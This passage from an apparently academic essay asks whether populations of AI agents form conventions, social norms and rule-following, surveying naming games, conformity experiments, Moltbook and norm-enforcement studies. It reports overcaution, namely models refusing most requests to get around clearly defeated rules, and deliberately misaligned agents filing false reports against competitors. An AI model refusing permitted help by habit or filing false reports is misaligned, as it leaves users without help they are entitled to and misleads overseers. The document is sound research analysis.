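If the rule delays ten jobs a week by three days each, it adds 30 days of waiting a week for these users. A successful complaint after two weeks would limit the total to 60 days, whether or not the rule had an author. If nobody can change the rule, the total reaches 1,560 days in a year, even if every user knows which engineer wrote it. Most of the damage therefore occurs because nobody can contest or repeal the rule.

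An author still matters for other reasons. The victims may want someone to blame, or someone to compensate them for the days they have lost. An author may also know what the rule was for, which helps others avoid repealing something useful. People who don't know who made a rule often don't know where to complain, so norms without authors are more likely to go unchallenged.

Abiri says that people need an accessible way to object, an impartial review within a published time and a remedy that corrects the problem. A complaints form alone doesn't meet these requirements. He warns that organizations can win acceptance by displaying procedures that change very little. A language model could make this easy by answering every complaint with sympathy while the queue stayed the same.

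A rule can be repealed without anyone answering for it. A script could cancel any queueing rule that fifty users objected to, and the Portuguese speakers could then free themselves from the unfair order without anyone owing them an explanation. But the same script would let fifty impatient users cancel a rule that put medical jobs first. Someone has to decide which objections are good and explain the decision to those who lose. That person answers for the rule, even if it began as a habit among programs that stopped running long ago. In the task log example, the obvious candidate is the operator, who would need to open the file before judging any objections.

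## Do AI populations form norms or only regularities?

The task log is a hypothetical example, written so that its agents complain and refuse work. To find out what real agents do, researchers have run laboratory games and studied posts on a social network for AI agents.

When AI agents converge on a behavior, that alone shows only a regularity. Convergence that rests on mutual expectations shows a convention, and criticism or punishment of breaches is evidence of something nearer a social norm. Each stronger claim needs better evidence, because copies of one model may converge through a shared bias rather than mutual expectations, and an agent may criticize a breach only because it learned to imitate people complaining online.

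### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a game that researchers had earlier run with people. In each round, a program picks two agents at random and shows each the same ten letters in a shuffled order. Each agent chooses one without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to maximize its own points given how its co-player behaves, and a record of its last five rounds. The prompt doesn't mention a group, and agents earn no points for agreement beyond the pair.

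The researchers ran the game with four models, and in each group all the agents came to choose the same letter. This took at most 15 rounds of the population for every model but the oldest. Groups of 200 agents also converged, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. The winning letter varied from run to run, although some letters won more often than others.

When the researchers cut the choice to two letters, Q and M, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 kept a letter that had just matched 99.4% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. This rule alone wouldn't produce agreement, because two mismatched agents would keep trading letters. To stop trading, agents have to look further back, and when they did, they favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. After the reverse sequence, an agent chose Q only 45.1% of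 the time.

Llama 3.1 agents had no clear preference on their first move but leaned towards M by their third, which gave later partners more reason to choose M too. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because testing an agent on its first move wouldn't reveal it. The name is slightly misleading, because each agent individually has the bias in how it responds to past games. An experimenter can find it by giving a single agent an invented record of those games.

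The researchers also tested how firmly a group holds to its letter. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter, then added agents that always played the other. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. Among AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The 2% was one agent in a population of 48. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

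These results go beyond a regularity. The agents' choices depend on what others do, since they give up an established letter once they meet enough agents using another, and a different letter would have served them equally well. But the results don't meet Lewis's full definition of a convention, which requires common knowledge across the population, because these agents don't know that there is a population. Not every agreement was a convention, either. In the Llama 3.1 groups that drifted away from their weaker letter, agents abandoned it while everyone else was still using it, so they hadn't been using it because the others did.

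Nothing in the game corresponds to a social norm. Both agents lose 50 points no matter which of them departed from the group's usual letter, and neither can object.

### Expecting a partner's choice or repeating a success

An agent might settle on the group's letter because it expects its next partner to use that letter, or because the letter has worked before. Only the first motive fits a convention. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) compared the two motives in a version of the naming game. Their agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the same payoffs and a choice of ten letters.

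Suppose an agent remembers two games. In the first, it chose M and its partner chose Y. In the second, it chose P and its partner again chose Y. If the agent expects partners to keep choosing as they have, it values each letter by how often partners chose it. If it learns only from reward, it values each letter by the average payoff it received when it chose that letter, and gives untried letters a value of zero.

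| Letter | Value if the agent predicts its partner | Value if the agent learns from its own rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 100 | 0 |
| M or P | −50 | −50 |
| Any other letter | −50 | 0 |

The first agent chooses Y. The second has no reason to prefer Y to the seven other letters it hasn't tried. Over 432 runs, the predicting rule fitted the agents' choices better than the reward rule did, whether the agents remembered two, five or ten games.

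The prompt had told the agents to use their history to decide which letter was most likely to succeed in the next round. That comes close to instructing them to predict their partners, which weakens what would otherwise seem to be the evidence needed to establish a convention. The prompt in the original naming game similarly asked the model to forecast a player's next move. The experiments therefore show that language models can form expectations about one another and act on them when asked to, but they are weaker evidence that agents do so unprompted.

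Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also gave 240 of the recorded histories to two models from other developers. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%. All three models therefore play in much the same way, which may be the obvious response to that prompt.

### Memory and contact

If copies of a model agreed only because they had the same training, they should agree without information about one another. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested this with groups of ten agents and made-up labels instead of letters. They ran each of five models nine times with agents that had no record of their partners' choices, and none of the 45 runs ended in agreement. When agents could see their last three or ten games, every run reached full agreement at some point.

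This is strong evidence that a shared bias isn't the whole explanation, at least for these models and labels. But the agreement didn't always last, and a label that a group adopts and then drops is at most a short-lived convention. Groups running on Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model, still agreed at the end in only 6 of 18 runs with memory, while groups running on the smaller and larger versions of the same model did so in all 18.

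Agents in real systems don't usually meet at random. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents in fixed networks, where each agent could play with only three neighbours. Some networks were decentralized, with short paths between any two agents. Others, which the researchers call centralized, had tight clusters or longer paths. The table gives the average number of games before a group settled into its final pattern, which could include several letters.

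| Network | Agents remember 2 games | Agents remember 10 games |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 419 | 615 |
| Centralized | 926 | 190 |

The centralized groups with long memories settled fastest, but more rival letters survived in them than in decentralized groups. Neighbours quickly agreed and then had little contact with agents that had settled on a different letter. Agents that linked different clusters matched their partners least often. As with regional dialects, agents coordinated within their clusters but not across the whole group. In both types of network, more rival letters survived when agents had longer memories, presumably because they kept acting on outdated experience.

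A cluster of five agents may therefore have a convention even if the full population of 16 doesn't, so asking whether "the population" has one can be the wrong question.

Saab and Abdallah found that a group can also divide itself. In groups that mixed four models, they let only agents with similar preferences meet, and 21 of 126 runs with memory ended in agreement. That number rose to 31 when the same agents took part in each round but met random partners, and to 78 when the researchers also spread the meetings evenly across all ten agents. An engineer who routes messages between like-minded agents, perhaps to save time, could therefore split a group without intending to.

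Some mixed groups stayed divided even though the models met often and each agreed easily with copies of itself. So identical training seems to make agreement easier, but it isn't enough to produce it. A convention that forms among 24 copies of one model is poor evidence that agents from different developers would form one.

### A thousand agents and the pull of the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) used much larger groups and a simpler task in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Half the agents start with one meaningless option and half with another. A program then picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of the other agents' current choices and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory and get no reward for agreeing. Öz (2026) reported on the published version that August in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

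The researchers describe the group by m, the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the group's size. They found that the probability of an agent choosing the first option was close to ½[1 + tanh(βm)] for nearly every model. The number β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet line up.

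Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses that option with probability 0.55. This is less than the option's current share of 60%, so its lead tends to shrink. If β is 3, the probability is 0.77 and the lead tends to grow. The dividing line is at β = 1.

Unanimity requires a stronger pull toward the majority. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent has about an e^(−2β) chance of choosing the other option. With β at 3, that is about 1 in 400, so a group of 50 would usually be unanimous, but a group of 1,000 would typically have two or three agents choosing the other option. To reach full agreement in a reasonable time, a group of N agents needs a β above about half the natural logarithm of N, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

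For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. In groups of 50, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never agreed in 20 attempts. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and more capable ones tended to follow the majority more strongly, so current models might reach agreement in larger groups.

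The experiment is impressive in scale but is weaker evidence of conventions than the naming game. The agents gain nothing by agreeing, so they have no coordination problem to solve, and each sees the full count, so it doesn't need to form expectations about the others. They produce a regularity by conforming. Leibo and colleagues could still count this regularity as a convention, because they define conventions by the weight of precedent. De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

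Agents also didn't reliably join even a unanimous group when the options were "yes" and "no", because the models were strongly biased toward "yes". The researchers therefore used the letters k and z and kept swapping them. Most rules that matter to anyone are more like "yes" and "no", since a model will be biased toward one option before it interacts with another agent.

### Whether the models already knew the game

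Researchers have written about naming games since the 1990s, and language models' training data probably includes some of their papers. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that behavior that seems to emerge in a group of models can't be distinguished from data leakage, in which models reproduce what they learned in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the naming-game researchers, agrees that contamination from training data is an important problem for this kind of work but maintains that it doesn't explain their main results.

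Both sides may be partly right, because leakage could explain why each agent is disposed to coordinate but not how a group arrives at its particular convention. A model that recognizes the game could know that players should copy their partners and that groups usually converge, but 24 separate agents can't work out from this which letter to converge on. They must get the letter from a shared bias or from one another, and the runs without memory suggest that a shared bias isn't enough.

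AI agents can have a real convention even if they learned how to coordinate from their training data, since children also learn this from others and their conventions are no less real. Learning from training data is a bigger problem for the claim that a group has formed a social norm. The letter M has no merit that a model could have learned about in training, but a model has certainly learned that people object to spam. If agents object to spam too, they may have learned to do so in training, without any influence from their group.

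### Agents that can report one another

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave agents a way to punish one another in three simulated settings. The agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots for users' approval, or caught fish in a shared lake. The researchers supplied the rules, adapting them from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's policies and a United Nations code on fishing. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and in the marketing setting the researchers asked them to. In the basic version, any report removed the reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

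Half the agents in each group were good and half were bad. In some runs, the researchers made the bad agents by training a model on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. In others, they prompted agents to win no matter what, sometimes with hints about misusing reports.

The bad agents broke more rules, but they also filed false reports against competitors. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the trained ones did this so often that the basic system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt then tried better ways of handling reports. They scored each by how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing the others, with 1 as the score for removing agents at random. These are the scores against the trained bad agents:

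| What the system does | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes anyone an agent reports | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Has a small model check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Checks, and removes agents whose reports fail | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Checks, and gives less weight to agents with a record of false reports | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Does the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

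The growing penalties stop an agent from hiding false reports among true ones. Every agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. After four true and four false reports, its reliability would be 6/11 (0.55) under the simpler weighting. If the first false report counts three times, the second six times, and so on, it falls to 6/37 (0.16). The version with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent.

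The study provides a good deal of evidence about how to design enforcement but little about whether agents form norms. The group didn't develop its own rules, and the platform carried out the punishment. The good agents' honest reports may show only that they follow instructions.

The false reports are more instructive, because they have the form of a sanction but express no disapproval. Accurate reports can also be made without disapproval. In the fishing setting, the trained bad agents reported mostly real offenders, and Ye and Steinhardt suggest they did so selfishly, because an agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone else. An observer who counted accurate reports might therefore conclude that these agents had accepted the rules, even though they broke them. To find out whether an agent disapproves, an experimenter would have to check whether it also reports breaches that do not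 harm it.

### Complaints on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network like Reddit, with thousands of communities, that opened in January 2026. AI agents post, comment and vote on it, and people are only supposed to watch. Nobody gave the agents a game to play, so norms could emerge there that no experimenter had put in. For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected the activity of about 148,000 agents over the network's first month.

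The researchers first looked for recurring types of post. A program grouped similar posts within each of 189 larger communities, and a language model judged whether each group reflected a norm. The model identified at least one group that did in 130 of the communities. This is evidence only of regularities, because posts in a community about poetry will resemble one another whether or not anyone expects them to.

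A flood of unwanted posts provided better evidence. Agents had begun trading a token called mbc-20 by publishing short blocks of code. On 9 February alone they published 356,389 of these, which was 96% of the day's posts. Feng and colleagues examined 160 communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency:

| | Communities with token posts | Communities without token posts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of communities | 47 | 113 |
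| Had at least one post discussing the tokens | 30 | 60 |
| Had at least one complaint | 21 | 30 |

At least one complaint appeared in 70% of the affected communities that discussed the tokens, but in only 45% of all affected communities. Across all 90 communities that discussed the tokens, 305 of 886 posts on the subject were complaints. One objected that mint spam had crowded out any real conversation.

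Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints from unaffected communities as agents enforcing norms across community boundaries. They may be right, but those agents could also have been complaining about the state of the whole network without accusing anyone of breaking a norm. The complaints would be better evidence of a local norm if agents had objected to token posts in a poetry community but accepted the same posts in a trading community.

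Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for enforcement in replies between agents, many of which run on software called OpenClaw. They classified 18.4% of 39,026 posts as containing instructions, and found that these posts drew a larger share of cautioning replies than other posts. Most replies were neutral. They identified instructions by keywords such as "run" or "must", and cautions by keywords such as "unsafe" or "risky". Posts that tell others to run something probably draw more replies containing "risky", even from agents that are only discussing the subject. Developers also train language models to warn people about danger, so agents may give these warnings without any influence from other agents on Moltbook.

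### Why the complaints go unanswered

In human groups, a person who is criticized often apologizes, explains or argues back, and everyone watching learns what the group will accept. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, looked for such exchanges in five Moltbook communities and five Reddit communities on similar subjects. Most of the Reddit comments were from before language models were common.

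| | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that get any reply | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returns | 40.9% | 1.2% |

The researchers found challenges by searching for phrases such as "that's wrong" or "source?". This worked much worse on Moltbook, where only 22% of the comments they found were actual challenges, compared with 66% on Reddit. Correcting for this reduces the gap in replies from about 33-fold to about 11-fold. In a stricter count, a language model judged whether the challenged author came back and dealt with the objection in an exchange of at least two comments. This happened after 34.4% of challenges on Reddit and after 4 of 1,005 (0.4%) on Moltbook.

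The findings about complaints and replies are compatible because Feng and colleagues counted agents that complained, while Zhang and colleagues counted agents that responded to a challenge. The complaints about tokens were also separate posts about the flood in general, not replies to the agents responsible. An agent can write such a post in one session and never return to Moltbook, and an agent that publishes token code may never open the page where others object to it.

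Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving challenges directly to four models. GPT-5.4 included an apology, a clarification or something similar in 40.9% of its responses when it could see the text of a challenge, compared with 7.8% when it couldn't. Showing it a comment of the same length on a related topic that contained no challenge made almost no difference, so it was responding to the disagreement itself. Telling an agent that someone had replied had less effect than showing it the reply. The agents on Moltbook may therefore fail to answer criticism mostly because the software doesn't show it to them.

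That answers one criticism of the models, but it doesn't show that the agents have a norm. A rule isn't in force if the agents that break it never learn that anyone minds. Complaints could still enforce the rule by influencing onlookers, as Leibo and colleagues' theory allows, if agents that read them then avoided posting token code. To show this, researchers would have to compare how agents behaved before and after reading complaints, because counting the complaints isn't enough.

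### How far the owners were steering

Every agent on Moltbook has an owner who set it up and can tell it what to do. An agent that complains about spam may be doing so because its owner is annoyed. Manik and Wang treat everything on the network as the work of autonomous agents, but they don't test this assumption, and public posts don't show what instructions an owner gave.

MoltNet contains some indirect evidence. Many agents have a written description of their character and interests, and Feng and colleagues measured how closely each agent's posts matched its own description. They set a threshold that only 5% of randomly paired posts and descriptions would pass, and 5.8% of the real posts and 11% of the comments passed it. So the descriptions had almost no detectable influence on what agents posted, although the large volume of token code may have lowered the figure for posts.

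This doesn't show that the agents acted independently, because owners can give direct orders that have nothing to do with the description. The token posts look like the result of such orders, since people would obviously want tokens that might be worth money, and it is hard to see what an agent would do with them. But the agents might also have copied the practice from one another, and the posts would look the same. The share of Moltbook's content that owners dictated is therefore unknown, and the complaints are weak evidence until someone measures it.

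Owners matter less to the finding about replies. If owners had been closely supervising their agents, more of the agents would probably have answered critics, as people on Reddit do.

### Conventions without norms

On this evidence, AI populations form conventions, at least in simple games with arbitrary options and a reward for matching. The agents adopt a label because others use it, give it up when others change, and fail to agree when they know nothing about one another. The main qualifications are that the prompts encouraged the agents to predict their partners and that the agents lacked common knowledge. An experimenter could address both by telling the agents about the group and removing the advice to predict their partners.

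The case for social norms is much weaker, because the evidence for each part of a norm comes from a different group of agents. The naming-game agents had no way to enforce the rule they arrived at, and Ye and Steinhardt's agents didn't make the rules they could enforce. On Moltbook, agents objected to one another's conduct without any researcher asking them to, but these objections seldom reached the offender and could have come from the agents' training or their owners.

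One experiment could test whether a group's convention has become a norm. Some groups would settle on M and others on Q. An agent would then watch two others play, one of which uses the wrong letter for that group, and could give up 10 points to take 30 from that player. An agent that only sought points would never do this, and one trained to dislike a particular letter would punish it in every group. But if agents gave up points to punish Q in M groups and M in Q groups, and stopped when their group changed its letter, their training couldn't have determined which letter to punish, and their owners would have no reason to care which was used. This would be good evidence that the convention had become something like a norm, especially if the agents also spared new players who couldn't have known it.

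## Do AI agents treat a rule as a reason?

When a rule changes, an agent guided by it should respond differently from one that only avoids penalties or repeats a pattern it learned from human text. Many AI agents copy the majority, so an experimenter also has to rule that out.

### Four changes to a rule

Suppose the task log has a second line, "No more than five test runs an hour." The agents believe the operator wrote it because the test server is slow, and they refuse work from any agent that exceeds the limit. Agent 7 would finish its job sooner with a sixth run. The table shows what Agent 7 would do after each of four changes, depending on what guides its behavior. The other agents keep to five runs throughout, but they stop refusing work at the first change and don't start again.

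| Change | Guided by the rule | Avoids penalties | Copies the majority | Repeats familiar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The others stop refusing work | Stops at five | Runs more | Stops at five | Stops at five |
| The operator repeals the limit | Runs more | Runs more | Stops at five | Stops at five |
| The agents learn that a stray script wrote the line, not the operator | Runs more, unless the rule has other support | Runs more | Stops at five | Stops at five |
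| The operator installs a server that can handle any number of tests | Runs more, or asks for an exception | Runs more | Stops at five | Stops at five |

Only the agent guided by the rule keeps to the limit without sanctions and drops it when the rule loses its force. The last two columns are identical, but an experimenter could tell those agents apart by having the other agents make ten runs an hour, since only the one that copies the majority would do the same. An experimenter could also identify an agent that cared about the slow server and not the rule, because it would keep to five runs after the repeal and change only when the new server arrived.

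An agent that obeys any text that looks like an instruction would also make more runs after the repeal. In the last two rows, nobody tells the agent what to do, so it has to work out for itself that a rule can depend on who made it or what it is for.

The new server is a difficult case because an agent that treats the limit as an exclusionary reason might leave the operator to decide whether the limit still makes sense. If the agent asked her to lift the limit, the request would show that it had taken the new server into account. An agent that never asked, however pointless the limit became, would seem to be following a fixed habit.

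### Requests to get around bad rules

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested something close to the last two changes, using rules that people impose on one another. They had a language model write 1,290 short messages from users who want help breaking a rule. In one, the user is a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The rule-makers range from national governments to landlords and clubs.

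In most of the messages, the user has a good reason not to comply with the rule. The rule-maker may have no authority, or the rule may be indefensible or obsolete. Someone may be applying a good rule unfairly, such as by imposing it retroactively, or the user may have a compelling reason for an exception. The remaining messages are controls, in which the rule is fair and a model should refuse.

The researchers used language models to screen the messages, keeping a case only if a moderate, impartial person would see at once that the rule didn't deserve compliance. They also rejected cases in which the user's method, such as forgery, would give a model a separate reason to refuse. Two human reviewers later checked 200 of the final cases, and each passed 98% of them.

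Pattison and colleagues sent the messages to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Another model, GPT-5.4, then classified the responses without knowing which model had written them. The models refused in 75.4% of the responses about defeated rules (14,650 of 19,430). This figure includes responses that offered sympathy or suggested a legal route but left the user unable to do what they had asked.

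The models helped with 24.6% of requests about defeated rules and 4.2% of requests about fair ones, so the defects made some difference. Many requests called for information that could be dangerous for other reasons, such as how to get past computer security. When the researchers excluded those requests, the models still refused 59.6% of requests about defeated rules, but the gap in help between defeated and fair rules widened to 33 percentage points.

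Of the responses about defeated rules, 57.5% discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. This includes responses that concluded the rule should stand. The true figure is probably lower, because GPT-5.4 found such discussion more often than human reviewers did.

### Obedience or habit

One interpretation is that the models treat a rule as a reason whatever its content, which philosophers call a content-independent reason. Similarly, a clerk may think a regulation is foolish, say so, and apply it anyway because she doesn't think the decision is hers. This interpretation would explain how a model can discuss what is wrong with a rule and still refuse to help someone break it.

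But a rule usually gives a content-independent reason only if whoever made it had the authority to do so. The clerk should stop applying the regulation if she learns that the ministry had no power to issue it. The models helped most often when the rule-maker lacked authority, but only in 32.9% of those cases, compared with 22.7% when the user had a good reason for an exception. Models that refuse about two-thirds of requests to get around unauthorized rules are hard to describe as respecting authority.

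The other interpretation is that the models have a habit of refusing such requests, and their reasoning doesn't control it. Pattison and colleagues lean towards this, and their figures support it. Models refused about 74% of the time when they considered whether the rule deserved compliance, and about 77% of the time when they didn't. If the reasoning controlled the refusal, the difference should be much larger, since the screening left only obvious injustices. However, these percentages combine all 18 configurations, so the connection could be stronger within some models.

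Both interpretations assume that the model is responding to the landlord's or the government's rule. It could instead be following its developer's rule against helping people evade rules, which nothing in the messages defeats. A developer could defend such a policy because a model receives only the user's side of the story and can't check it. The differences between models also look like differences in policy. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of requests about defeated rules and 33.5% of requests about fair ones, while the five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of requests about defeated rules. An experimenter could investigate this by telling the models that their developer doesn't object to helping people evade unjust rules.

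On balance, a habit explains the refusals better than respect for rules does. But it can't be the whole explanation, because when the information was harmless, the models helped much more often with bad rules than with good ones.

The study provides little evidence about norms among AI agents because it used human rules that applied to the user, not to the model. Each model also answered alone, so it had no other agents to copy and faced no sanctions.

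### Following a wrong majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. The others were secretly working with him, and people often agreed with them. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapts the experiment for 12 open-weight models that can process images. In the simplest version, a model sees a reference color and chooses which of two squares matches it. The prompt may also list other participants' answers, all of them wrong.

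The main result, reported for a general audience in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), is that models made mistakes about images when shown other, wrong answers. The researchers used only images that a model always got right by itself, so the mistakes must have come from the other answers. Some models ended up wrong almost every time. In most models, errors kept rising as the number of wrong answers grew to ten, whereas people's errors level off at 30–40% after three or four. A few correct answers among the wrong ones greatly reduced the effect.

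It can be sensible to follow other participants' answers. If ten of them say that A matches, that is some evidence that it does, and a model may lack information about its own reliability. Bellina and colleagues therefore told models either that the other participants would see their answers or that their answers would stay private. The evidence was the same in both cases, but most models conformed more when told that the others would see their answers. This resembles the first of the four changes, because a private answer can't attract disapproval. But nobody had threatened disapproval, and the models may have imitated how people behave when others are watching.

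Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found a smaller effect with written questions. When seven participants gave the same wrong answer, the 12 open-weight models they tested adopted it in 13.3% of trials. The share rose to 16.4% when the model and the participants were all in "Group Blue", and fell to 4.2% when the participants were in "Group Green". The groups differed only in name, so the models weren't just weighing evidence. A correct answer from one member of the majority's group made no difference, unlike in the color task.

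These experiments used open-weight models, many of them small. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) asked frontier models the same question many times, with and without a false consensus, and found that they conform too.

Conformity can also keep a whole population at its current opinion. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) again showed agents everyone's current choice, but used 100 pairs of opinions instead of the meaningless letters from the experiment with a thousand agents. To describe the results, they added a model's own leaning, h, to the earlier formula. An agent supports the first opinion with probability ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))], where m is that opinion's lead over the other and β is the strength of the majority's pull.

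Suppose β is 2 and one agent in ten supports the first opinion, so m is −0.8. If the agents lean slightly towards that opinion, with h at 0.2, the next agent supports it with probability 0.08. This is less than the opinion's current share of 0.10, so the minority tends to shrink, even though the probability would be 0.69 if the group were evenly divided. If h is 0.5 instead, the probability is 0.23 and the minority tends to grow until it becomes the majority.

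Groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B came to favor gender self-identification over classification by biological sex when they started evenly split. When nine in ten agents started out favoring biological sex, virtually every group kept that position. But the groups always came to prefer renewable energy to fossil fuels, however few agents supported it at first. The researchers also added 35 agents that never changed their opinion on the gender question. After these agents were removed, the group kept the position they had pushed it into.

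These agents had no rule, reward or memory. An observer who found 50 of them holding a position they would have rejected if they had started evenly split might easily conclude that a norm was keeping them there. To exclude conformity as the explanation, an experimenter has to make the rule conflict with what the majority does, for example by repealing the rule while the other agents carry on as before.

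### Familiar games with new payoffs

An agent that repeats familiar text should keep behaving as usual even when this no longer benefits it. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, in altered versions of well-known experiments. One was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of 100 points. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject offers below about a third, although they would gain points by accepting, and researchers usually interpret this as a reaction to unfairness.

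In the altered version, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting an offer, so it does best by rejecting anything lower. At first the models played both roles, and most never offered between 30 and 40 points, the only range in which a responder following the human pattern would act differently from one maximizing its points. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same series of offers, from 10 to 50 points, and looked for the lowest offer it would accept in each version.

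| Effect of the new payoffs on the lowest offer a model accepted | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to 40, as the payoffs require | 1 |
| Moved part of the way | 2 |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| Appeared only in the altered game, near the human level | 1 |
| No clear threshold in the altered game | 3 |

Only R1-Distill got it right, and it was the only one of the twelve models with special training in reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including offers of 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game, but in the altered one it rejected offers of up to 30 points and accepted offers of 33 and 37. Neither self-interest nor a concern for fairness explains accepting 33 points when rejecting them would have earned it 40. The model seems to have reproduced the point at which people stop rejecting offers.

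The same model showed another sign of recall in a repeated game where cooperating had the higher payoff whatever the other player did. It cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. People also defect more at the end of the ordinary game, where they can gain by it.

People contribute more to a shared fund when they can take points from one another at their own expense. When AI agents had the same option, final contributions fell in four of the nine models with enough data. Those four models behave neither like agents that avoid penalties nor like agents guided by a rule.

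The benchmark also included a naming game in which all agents saw the same ten names in the same order. With several models, groups of agents agreed from the first interactions, always on the first name listed. When each agent saw the names in its own order, most of these groups still settled on one name, but took longer. With some models, agents can therefore agree largely because they prefer the same name, although they seem to need some interaction when they don't see the names in the same order.

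Although responding to new payoffs isn't the same as being guided by a rule, a model that doesn't respond when rejecting an offer now earns 40 points seems unlikely to respond when a rule has lost its purpose. However, these were small models, and the one trained in reasoning succeeded, so larger or more recent models might not do as badly.

### What a stated reason is worth

Researchers can ask an agent why it followed a rule. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), for example, includes a study of how language models rationalize their own conformity. But an explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have caused the answer. The model has to produce a plausible continuation of text that already contains the answer, and it might produce the same explanation if an experimenter had written that answer.

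Writing out its reasoning before it answers can change how a model behaves. When Soffer and colleagues told their models to reason first, conformity to the wrong majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Bin Tareaf found that an instruction to reason step by step lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of cooperation by 99 percentage points. But GPT-5.4 helped people get around defeated rules about equally often when it reasoned first (9.7% of requests) and when it didn't (9.9%).

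Even when reasoning changes a model's answer, the stated reasons may not be the ones that led to it. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models that reasoned first still adopted the wrong answer slightly more often when it came from their own color group (8.0% of trials) than when it came from the other (4.8%). Unless the models wrote that they trusted their own color more, their reasoning left out something that influenced them. Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less often when Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, though no sensible account of its reasons would include the order.

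What a model recognizes about its situation may also have little connection with what it does. Outside the games, Bin Tareaf asked the models whether they recognized each experiment from its instructions, and their answers didn't predict how they played. Pattison and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that language models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from whether to refuse it. A model could therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

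People also misjudge the causes of their own conduct, as the bystander experiments showed, but we still consider their explanations and check them against what they do. If agent 7 says that it keeps to five test runs because the server is slow, it should drop that limit when the operator installs a fast one. If it says that it keeps to five because the operator made the rule, it should respond when it learns that she didn't. A stated reason that correctly predicts such changes is good evidence of why the agent acts, even if the agent can't observe its own workings.

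An experimenter can also edit the agent's reasoning. Suppose agent 7 writes, "I've used my five runs, so I'll wait." The experimenter changes this to "The operator has lifted the limit, so I'll carry on" and lets the agent continue. If it still waits, something other than its written reasoning determines what it does. If it carries on, the written reasoning affects what it does, though this could be because the agent obeys any text that looks like a decision.

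### Testing a norm that the agents made

To learn whether AI agents can treat their own norms as reasons, an experimenter would have to apply all four changes to a rule a group of agents had made. Pattison and colleagues used rules people had made for other people. The models in the conformity experiments had no rule to follow, and Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of games whose rules he had supplied.

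The experiment could begin with 40 groups of ten agents, with each group sharing a slow test server. The groups would propose rules, vote on them and decide how to treat agents that broke them. The most informative rules would have no counterpart in human text, such as one that let only agents working on odd-numbered jobs run tests before noon.

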